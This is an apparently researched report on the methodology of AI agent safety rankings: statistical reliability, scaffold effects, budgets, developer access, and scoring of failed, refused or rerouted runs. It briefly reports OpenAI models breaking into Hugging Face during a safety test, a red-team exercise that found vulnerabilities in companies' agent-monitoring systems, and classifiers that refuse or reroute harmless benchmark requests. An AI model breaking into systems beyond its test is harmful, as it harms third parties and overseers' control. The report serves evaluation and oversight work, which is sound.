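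| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The top tier consists of the models whose plausible ranges of ranks all share at least one position. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the two tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.90-point adjustment.

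In simulations where Xu and colleagues knew the true scores, the correction cut the mean excess in the top score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error for a single ranking fell less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction can't account for versions that a developer tested and hid, or for the chance that a model would answer differently on a second run. Larger benchmarks also reduce the excess, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

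None of the 14 benchmarks measures safety, but the two with 50 tasks needed adjustments of 3 to 4 points, and many agent safety tests are also small. Wang and colleagues ran 44 AgentHarm tasks per model, and their models in third to sixth place scored 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Such small gaps on so few tasks are not a sound basis for ranking those four models.

### How many scaffolds to use

If a ranking uses one scaffold for every model, readers can't tell whether the top model is safer or merely suits that scaffold. Hardy and colleagues measured how much this matters on the nine capability benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their formula gives the reliability of a ranking of models when every model runs on the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds:

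Reliability = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/t + V(MS)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

V(M) is the variance of the lasting differences between models, which the ranking is meant to capture. V(MT) reflects how much the models' relative scores change from task to task, and V(MS) reflects how much they change from scaffold to scaffold. V(rest) is the variance from everything else, including luck. A reliability of 1 means the scores reflect only lasting differences between models, and 0 means they reflect none. The formula leaves out the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect doesn't change the ranking.

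Adding tasks shrinks the two terms divided by t but not V(MS)/s, so even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed V(M) / [V(M) + V(MS)/s].

Suppose V(M) = 1, V(MS) = 1, V(MT) = 2 and V(rest) = 3.29, which are invented but reasonable values. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 0.47. Doubling the tasks to 100 raises it to 0.49, and unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.50. Running the original 50 tasks in a second scaffold takes as many runs as doubling the tasks but raises reliability to 0.64.

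The real benchmarks show a similar pattern. Hardy and colleagues estimated that the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.148 on Online Mind2Web to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard. Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks, and by only 0.005 on Online Mind2Web.

Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994. They use the same scores as rankings of models, but here a good match between model and scaffold counts as a real advantage. A ranking of systems suits someone buying a finished product, but someone choosing a model to build on needs a ranking of models, which is much less reliable.

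They also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the estimates ran from 0.151 to 0.852. They are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the lowest estimate runs from 0.004 to 0.577. It follows from the formula that testing few scaffolds limits reliability, but how much it does so on any one benchmark is uncertain.

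### One scaffold, opposite effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence on how scaffolds affect safety scores. Gringras publicly registered the study's design before collecting data, then tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, one copy of the model criticised another copy's answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had separate copies of the model answer them, and merged the answers.

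Across 60,112 scored answers, the ReAct and critic scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The effects varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 11.0% to 29.8%, according to Gringras's earlier summary, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 38 points to about two.

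The average over all four benchmarks changes enough to reorder the models:

| Model | Direct | Rank | Map-reduce | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 1 | 69.7% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 2 | 66.5% | 4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 3 | 66.8% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 4 | 55.1% | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 5 | 67.9% | 2 |

Llama moves from last place to second, mainly because the other models get worse. The table omits the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, which has no valid sycophancy results. Its direct average of 89.6% is the highest of the six because it leaves out sycophancy, by far the hardest of the four benchmarks. Without sycophancy, Opus would average about 94%.

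It's less clear that the models became more or less safe. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options before passing the parts on, which left the copies answering open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked matched questions in both formats. The open-ended version scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on bias, partly because the two formats needed different scoring methods. So map-reduce changed the test as well as the agent. Real users seldom supply answer options, which makes it hard to say what the drop would mean in a product.

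The results also call for caution because the scaffolds had no access to outside tools and the benchmarks grade a model's answers rather than an agent's actions. Gringras also used Opus to build much of the test code, though map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when Opus was left out. The study shows that safety scores can depend heavily on the combination of model and scaffold, but how often this happens on tests such as AgentHarm is still unknown.

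Evaluators can also use their budget to add more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine capability benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. This works when the benchmarks measure something in common, which safety benchmarks may not do. A combined score over Gringras's four benchmarks has an estimated reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anything from useless to very good.

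### Fixing the roster in advance

It's better to define a roster by a rule than by a list of names, because a rule lets anyone work out which models belong and notice if one is missing. One such rule is "the newest general-purpose model that each developer sells through a public API on 1 January, for every developer with at least a stated number of users". Models that meet the rule stay in the table even when the evaluator can't access them.

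The rule should also cap the number of models per developer so that one company with many releases can't dominate the findings. It should fix the settings that effectively create separate versions of a model, such as the level of reasoning effort. It should also name the scaffolds, because an evaluator who picks them after seeing the scores is again choosing the best of several results.

How many models to test depends on how the results will be used. A company choosing between four models needs to test only those four. Showing that two benchmarks conflict requires several times as many models, from a range of developers. Researchers who report such a conflict should recalculate the correlation between the benchmarks with each developer left out in turn, as Wang and colleagues did. If the correlation changes sign, they should present the finding as a result about the models tested rather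 than about AI models in general.

Rules for excluding a model must not depend on its scores. In the last stage of their expansion, Wang and colleagues kept new models if their runs had worked properly, regardless of the results. This is sensible, but it can still exclude weaker models more often, since their runs fail more often for technical reasons. Rankings should list the excluded models, with the reason beside each name.

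A plan is more convincing if outsiders can check its date. Gringras registered the study on a public archive and published a list of departures from the plan, such as adding Mistral Large 2. Gringras also added the sycophancy benchmark later, after noticing that the original questions didn't measure sycophancy. Readers can see these changes and discount them. Wang and colleagues also wrote down their plans before each stage, but no independent party recorded the dates, and they rightly call all their analyses exploratory.

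Developers who supply results should agree beforehand that the evaluator will publish every score, including those for versions they decide not to release. If they refuse, the evaluator should at least report in the ranking how many versions the developers tested, or that they wouldn't disclose the number.

### Which empty cell to fill next

Few evaluators can afford every run, so they must prioritize. One approach is to skip runs whose results can be predicted from others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.93 points, or 4.55 points if the five have to be cheap. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) similarly uses correlations between benchmarks to choose those that best predict the others.

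Predicting a model's missing result from its result on another benchmark works much better for capability than for safety. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r, knowing a model's result on one reduces the variance in predictions for the other by roughly r². For InjecAgent and AgentHarm, r is −0.33, so an InjecAgent result reduces the variance by only about 11%, and evaluators will have to run AgentHarm to know how a model does on it.

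A better order for a safety ranking is:

1. Give every model on the roster a result on one shared benchmark, in one shared scaffold.
2. Run a second scaffold on the same tasks for a handful of models from different developers, including some near the top and bottom. If the order barely changes, one scaffold may be enough for the rest. If it changes a lot, either extend the second scaffold to every model or present the results as a ranking of systems.
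3. Add a benchmark for a risk that the table doesn't cover yet, and run it on the whole roster. A new column with five models in it helps very little.
4. Spend what remains on extra tasks and repeat runs for models whose scores are close, if someone's decision depends on which is safer.

The evaluator should write down the testing order and a stopping point before starting. The order can depend on earlier results, as it does in the second and fourth steps. If the table includes all the results that guided those choices, the results left out are missing at random in Rubin's sense, and an analyst can allow for them. But an evaluator who reruns a model until its score looks right, and reports only the last run, recreates the problem of the 27 variants.

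## Paying for runs and getting access to models

An evaluator who has chosen the models and scaffolds still has to pay for the runs, and can test some models only with the developer's permission. Both requirements leave gaps in the results, concentrated in particular kinds of models.

### Working out a budget

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for HAL, an average of $1.84 per run. Testing 20 models on five benchmarks of 100 tasks each, with three runs per task, would take 30,000 runs and cost about $55,000 at that average.

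The real cost could easily be several times lower or higher. Running one model on ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks cost $13 on average, or about 13 cents per task. Online Mind2Web cost over $450 for 300 tasks, or about $1.50 per task. If all five benchmarks were as cheap as ScienceAgentBench, the 30,000 runs would cost about $3,800. It's therefore worth trying ten tasks from each benchmark on one cheap and one expensive model before committing to a budget.

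Some of the money spent on runs will be wasted. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on a customer service benchmark before discovering that its official scaffold showed the models examples from the test, and they had to throw those results out. When saving money, evaluators tend to cut repeat runs first. HAL ran most of its evaluations only once because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model.

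New test material can cost more than the runs. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) describes a testing company whose client asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark. The tasks would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a single flaw would use up the whole budget above.

### How prices push models out of the table

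Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and quote prices per million tokens. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for input and 188 times as much for output.

The price gap among models on general sale has since narrowed to about 80 to 1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the cheap end, OpenAI charged 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output on GPT-6 Luna in September 2026.

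HAL's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 per run. The table below is based on an assumed 110,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per run, and 1,500 runs per model (five benchmarks of 100 tasks, with each task run three times).

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of 1,500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | $15 / $75 | $3,038 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | $0.10 / $0.40 | $20 |
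| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $1,620 each |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $405 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $152 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $20 |

Testing ten models at Fable's price and ten at Luna's would cost about $16,400. An evaluator with $5,000 who wants to fill as many rows as possible would test all ten cheaper models and two of the expensive ones. The eight untested models would all be expensive ones, which tend to be the most capable and so could do the most damage as agents. The same money would cover all 20 models, with noisier scores, if the evaluator ran each task once instead of three times and used 90 tasks per benchmark.

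Assuming that models use equal numbers of tokens is a simplification. On six of HAL's nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, so the cost gap between strong and weak models may be wider than the gap in price per token. The scaffold also affects cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

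Price is also the documented reason HAL has no Opus 4.1 results on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Opus would cost about $20,000, half the cost of the entire project, and tested Sonnet 4 instead. If the estimate covered both of Opus's reasoning settings in both of the benchmark's scaffolds, it comes to 1,200 attempts at about $17 each. They left Opus out because of the budget, not a bad score, so the missing results don't show how well it would have done. Sonnet's result doesn't show that either, even though the same company makes both models.

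### Making the money go further

Prompt caching probably saves the most. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached tokens instead of $8, although writing new text to the cache costs $10 per million. If four fifths of the input came from the cache and OpenAI billed the rest at $10 per million, a run in the example above would cost about 46 cents instead of $1.08. HAL's cost figures ignored cache savings for one of its coding scaffolds, so its $1.84 average may be somewhat high.

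Google charges half price for batch jobs, which return their answers later. Batch jobs suit R-Judge, which needs only one reply per record, but not AgentDojo, where the agent needs each reply before it can take its next step.

Google also offers some models for free, but it uses what free users send to improve its products. It doesn't do this with what paying users send. An evaluator who runs a private safety test on the free service gives the test to Google, and future models may do better on it only because they were trained on it.

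Budgets also go out of date quickly because model prices change. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on January 1, 2027, while OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. An evaluator who leaves out a result because of price should record the estimated cost, so that someone can add the result when the price falls.

### What evaluators receive from developers

Many evaluators get some of their runs free. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced agents, is funded by donations. It doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it does use "significant free tokens", and says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. It doesn't say how much these are worth. Its founder wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from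 conflicting incentives".

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that also runs capability benchmarks, has closer commercial ties to AI developers. Its *Funders* lists work with OpenAI on the FrontierMath benchmark, model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. The list gives no amounts and may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. It also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

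A large donor could easily afford to fund a full safety ranking without money from the developers. In July 2026, the funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, enough for about 326,000 runs at HAL's average cost, or nearly eleven tables of the size budgeted above.

### Whether the help affects scores or coverage

Help from developers could affect scores or which models get scored. There is little public evidence that free credits have changed agent safety scores. Most of these benchmarks grade the agent with code or fixed criteria, which gives evaluators little room to favor a developer. But evaluators still decide how long to look for problems and which settings to try. A developer that recognizes an evaluator's account could serve it a more cautious version of the model. The evaluator can check for this by rerunning a sample of tasks from an ordinary paid account under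 another name, if the provider's terms allow it.

There is better evidence that dependence affects what evaluators write about their results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR says that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the process. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

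That last choice is partly good practice, since nobody should publish weakly supported accusations, but the report doesn't describe a matching reluctance to make flattering claims. The companies had less control than in some of METR's earlier work, because they could decide only which of their private information went into the public report and couldn't veto the report itself.

Any company could leave METR's pilot silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether companies other than the four named participants joined and then left. METR's staff may not know either, because *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) restricts details of unreleased models, including which company made them, to the researchers directly involved.

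HAL is weaker evidence that credits affect coverage. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to test its models, and four of the nine models in the original table are OpenAI's. The table's two missing results are both from Anthropic models, which fits that explanation, but the price of Opus 4.1 is enough to explain them.

A simple safeguard is to pay for one full set of runs on every model with independent funding, and to use developers' credits only for extra repeats. The credits then make some scores more precise but don't affect which models have scores.

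### Spending limits and suspended accounts

Evaluators who have enough money can still be held up by providers' usage limits. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest spending tier, and that spending more required special approval. At that rate, the missing Opus runs would have taken four months. The team also hit request limits at every provider, so evaluators had to run tests one after another or negotiate for more capacity.

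Safety tests can also get an account suspended, because they consist of requests that the developer's terms of service forbid. OpenAI automatically sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, it gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organization loses access to GPT-5.

OpenAI says it currently applies these blocks to suspicious biology and chemistry requests, so AgentHarm's fraud and harassment tasks probably wouldn't trigger them, but it also says the criteria may change. A suspension would leave every later GPT-5 cell in the table empty, including those for harmless tasks. Evaluators should ask for written permission before they start and save the tests most likely to trigger a suspension for last.

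In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue any researcher who tests models in good faith, and not to suspend their account. OpenAI and Anthropic instead let organizations apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity or life sciences work, and the company decides whom to accept. These programs are useful for tests in those two fields, but someone who wants to see whether an agent will help with fraud or harassment may not qualify.

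The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The requirement applies to evaluators the company engages, so it doesn't give every outside researcher a right to test the models.

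### Models open only to vetted organizations

Some models aren't on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Mythos has the same price and underlying model as Fable 5.2, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some cybersecurity and biology requests or pass them to weaker models. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved users, who pay $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens.

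A Fable result can't replace a missing Mythos result, because the two differ in the safeguards that a safety test might measure. Published tables make them easy to confuse. In Anthropic's benchmark table, the "Fable 5.2" column lists 76.3% for a cybersecurity test, but a small label marks it as Mythos 5.2's score, so anyone who copies the number without the label credits it to the wrong product.

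Governments can also block access to a model. Export controls made Anthropic's Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organizations with the US government's approval. At that point, evaluators elsewhere could not buy access, whatever their budget.

A ranking of products that anyone can buy can reasonably exclude Mythos, but one presented as covering the most capable agents should list it with an empty row and explain why the results are missing. Leaving it out would hide that only a small group can check how the less restricted version behaves.

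### Access before release

Testing before release can catch problems while the developer still has time to fix them, but it depends even more on the developer's cooperation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three levels:

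- AL1: evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, with minimal background information.
- AL2: evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and receive substantial information about it.
- AL3: evaluators can examine all of the model's internals and retrain it, with comprehensive information.

AL1 is enough to run AgentHarm, InjecAgent or AgentDojo, which need only a model's answers and tool calls. The higher levels help evaluators find abilities or vulnerabilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. Time is usually a more pressing problem for a ranking than the level of access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

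A week may be enough for a standard benchmark. The 1,500 runs in the earlier example use about 172 million tokens, so finishing in five days means processing about 24,000 tokens a minute, day and night. That leaves no time to fix a broken scaffold and start again, and several testers may be sharing the same allowance. Short windows are most limiting for new tests designed for the particular model.

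In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the access that eight developers gave outside evaluators. The table also includes Charnock and colleagues' figure for Anthropic.

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under a week for two named evaluators | early version of the model | evaluators, after company review |
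| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | filters off, or a version without refusal training | evaluators, after company review; no approval needed for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | filters off | company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | over 5 weeks | version without refusal training | evaluators, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | not stated | version without refusal training | evaluators, without approval after release |
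| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | "Not Mentioned" | "Not Mentioned" | "Not Mentioned" |

The length of evaluators' access to a model is a poor guide to how much the public learns. xAI reported giving its evaluators more time than Anthropic did, but it didn't name them, and its entry rests on its own survey answers, so outsiders can't check what the evaluators did or found. Readers know who Anthropic's evaluators were and have at least the company's summary of their findings. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators for their time and, like xAI, didn't name them.

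"Not Mentioned" doesn't mean that no testing took place. Meta, for example, took part in METR's pilot a few months later. Since Meta and DeepSeek released the weights of Llama 4 and R1, outsiders could also test those models after release without permission. The gap is more serious for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has no public weights.

Pre-release results need a version label. OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of GPT-5 as well as launch candidates, and a version without refusal training will do much worse on AgentHarm than the public product. Such a result helps show what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but it doesn't belong in the same column as results for models with their safeguards on.

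Axios reported that by July 2026 some evaluators had only days to study a new model, down from weeks. They often shared a single endpoint with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." The article relies on a small number of testers, some anonymous, but METR's account of its own pilot supports Chan's point.

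### The case for restricting access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving access. A version of a model that never refuses could help an attacker, and someone who learns how a safety filter works can find ways around it. Charnock and colleagues add that the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its design to competitors. Evaluators who work with several companies might also accidentally pass secrets between them.

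METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. A developer could reasonably refuse to give a similar model to an evaluator with weaker security than the developer's.

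The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also raises practical objections. It says few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing, and evaluators' results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards. Its members prefer to decide when to bring in outsiders, and how deeply to involve them, based on whether they expect to learn something useful. This is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but it also lets each developer decide when to go without outside review.

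Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, activity logs and tools that hide sensitive details could reduce most of the risks. They rely mainly on practices from other industries, and some of the tools are still too slow for large models. These measures would probably work for most testing, but they may not be enough for full access to the most dangerous models.

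The security case for restricting access is strong for Mythos 5.2 and for models without refusal training. It is much weaker for ordinary safety benchmarks on public products, because evaluators get only the access other customers already have. The main difficulty with these benchmarks is that an automated filter can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who sends the same request. Registering test accounts in advance would solve much of this problem at little risk to the developer.

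### Cooperation leaves a longer record of faults

A developer that lets more people test its models will usually have more known faults. Up to early November, METR's list of updates for 2026 includes eight reviews, evaluations and security exercises that each concern one company, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. Both companies let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking the systems they use to monitor their agents, and both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The list has no such exercise for Google, Meta or xAI, so readers know of no comparable vulnerabilities in those companies' systems.

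Suppose every company is equally safe, and each assessment independently has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault. A company with six assessments has a 1 − 0.7^6 = 88% chance of at least one serious fault on record. With two assessments the chance is 51%, and with none it is zero. A reader who ranks the companies by fewest known faults will put the untested company first.

However, companies that expect good results may be more willing to invite testers, in which case the companies that don't invite them are less safe on average. Testing also gives a developer the chance to fix the problems evaluators find. And a company that cooperates gets some say over what the evaluators publish, which can make its record look better than it should. Nobody has measured the combined effect, so an untested model's safety should count as unknown, not as average or good.

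Running every model on the same tests reduces the bias. A ranking should use benchmarks that an outsider can run on public products without special help. Findings from private access should go in a separate list that states how many assessments each company allowed, because two faults in six assessments is a much lower rate than two in one. The list should also include companies that allowed none, with a zero for assessments and the faults column left blank.

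## Scoring runs that fail, are blocked or are rerouted

Evaluators who have the money and permission to test a model can still end up with half a result. A cell contains a single number, which looks the same whether the model gave usable answers to all 300 test items or to 116 of them. Several problems can cause the gap:

| Problem | What happens | Likely effect on a safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable output | The scorer can't interpret the answer | The item drops out or counts as safe |
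| No support for tool calls | The agent can't act | No result, or a high score because the agent did nothing |
| Provider's filter | The request never reaches the model, or the run stops partway | The item counts as safe |
| Fallback | A different model answers | The named model gets the other model's result |
| Exhausted budget | The run reaches a limit on steps, tokens or money | Any harm the agent would have done later goes unseen |
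| Ungraded task | The grader never runs | The score depends on what the software stores by default |

On a capability benchmark, most of these problems lower the score. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. On AgentHarm, by contrast, a harm score of zero is the best possible result.

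### Answers that nobody can score

Suppose a model faces 300 planted attacks and gives usable answers on 116 of them. Ten of the attacks succeed. Its safety score depends on what the evaluator does with the other 184 answers:

| Treatment of the 184 unusable answers | Calculation | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 106 / 116 | 91% |
| Count them as safe | 290 / 300 | 97% |
| Count them as failures (successful attacks) | 106 / 300 | 35% |

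A rival model with 300 usable answers scores 85%. It ranks below the first model if the evaluator leaves out the first model's unusable answers or counts them as safe, and above it if the evaluator counts them as failures. The gap between a model's highest and lowest possible scores always equals its share of unusable answers, so the first model's gap is 61 percentage points.

An evaluator can calculate how many of the unusable answers would have to contain a successful attack to change the order. The rival scored 85%, which means 45 attacks succeeded against it. The first model would match that if 35 of its 184 unusable answers contained a successful attack, a rate of 19%. The rate among its usable answers was 9%, so the order changes only if attacks succeeded more than twice as often among the unusable ones. Reading a few dozen of those would give the evaluator some idea whether that's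 plausible.

The 116 usable answers come from a real case, Llama-3.1-8B on InjecAgent. Across the 22 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the valid-output rate ran from 38.7% to 100%. They published each model's score under all three treatments, and these four rows show how much the choice can matter:

| Model | Usable answers out of 300 | Unusable left out | Unusable = safe | Unusable = attack succeeded |
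|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 77.7% |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 297 | 71.0% | 71.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 73.7% | 12.3% |

GPT-4.1-nano beats o3-mini unless unusable answers count as successful attacks. Llama-3.1-8B, normally far behind Gemini-2.5-Flash, passes it if they count as safe.

Another option is to exclude models whose valid-output rate falls below a minimum. For R-Judge, Wang and colleagues required usable verdicts on at least 90% of the records. This rule removed Qwen3-32B and, in a later stage, GPT-5, which gave usable verdicts on only 20.1%, so the problem isn't confined to weak models. They set no minimum for InjecAgent, where a 90% rule would have left eight of the 22 models. A minimum prevents the worst comparisons, but it also discards the excluded models' partial results, so it seems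 better to keep each model and show the range.

### Two models without AgentHarm results

AgentHarm's scoring rule counts a failed harmful attempt as safe. Wang and colleagues kept that rule but required the run itself to have worked. Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B had no such runs, so they were left out. This could have affected the paper's strongest finding, a correlation of +0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. The correlation covers 19 models and adjusts for their general knowledge.

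To see how much the two missing AgentHarm scores mattered, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 for each and recalculated the correlation for all 10,201 (101 × 101) combinations. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78.

The margin of error was more sensitive to the missing models. Wang and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly resampling the developers in the table, and the 95% interval for the original 19 models ran from +0.17 to +0.97. Adding the two missing models with a score of 0.90 each widened the interval to between −0.22 and +0.90, which includes zero.

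That case is quite plausible. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 on AgentHarm despite having the fewest usable answers on InjecAgent. Qwen-2.5-7B had the second fewest on InjecAgent and Command-R the fourth fewest. If Qwen-2.5-7B and Command-R handle tools as badly on AgentHarm as they do on InjecAgent, they would get high safety scores too. The link between the two tests is therefore fairly well supported for models that can complete AgentHarm's tasks, but uncertain for models that can't.

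### Runs that never reach the grader

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) includes an airline test in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on this test in both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, its own general-purpose scaffold. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that the success rate on the 41 tasks involving the reservation database was 13 percentage points lower with the Generalist than with Tool-Calling.

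Much of this came from how the Generalist ended its conversations. The grader runs only if the agent uses a tool that ends the episode, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without triggering either. As a result, the grader scored 51% of the Generalist's runs, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's. HAL stored the ungraded runs as failures.

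Liu replayed the saved actions from the ungraded runs in the same simulated environment and graded them by the benchmark's own rule, without running any model again. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed to a tie.

The correction somewhat favors the Generalist. Most of the gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up, which count as passed whenever the database ends up unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change to the database, success rose from 28% to 33%. But the same lenient rule already applied to Tool-Calling, so the new comparison is fairer than the old one. It doesn't settle the order for individual models, most of which have only 41 or 82 Generalist runs.

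HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and marked the Generalist's results as a lower bound, but left the published scores unchanged.

In a safety benchmark, this fault could have the opposite effect on scores. If the check for a successful attack never runs and the software stores "no attack" by default, an agent that ends its runs in an unusual way will look more secure. Liu recommends publishing the fraction of runs that were graded beside every score, as in "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". *Rollout Cards*, which Liu cites, audited 50 research repositories and found that none reported failed or skipped runs.

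Regrading can introduce errors, so an evaluator should test the method on runs with a known correct grade before trusting its results. When Liu regraded four saved files from another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, the benchmark's official command treated one type of agent as another and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command printed them as ordinary results.

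### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic caused the gaps in the results for its model Claude Fable 5. It released the model on June 9, 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request before the model answers. These screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, flagged requests were refused unless the tester had turned on the fallback.

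Anthropic argued that Fable could seriously help attackers, and that security professionals and criminals can ask the same question. It made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. It considered an answer from Opus much better for users than a refusal, and said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

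Benchmarks contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use does, so independent testers usually saw higher rates. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, tested Fable before release with the fallback on. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used the fallback, after a high rate of refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collected results from several testers.

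| Benchmark | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | about 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam (long agent tasks) | about 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
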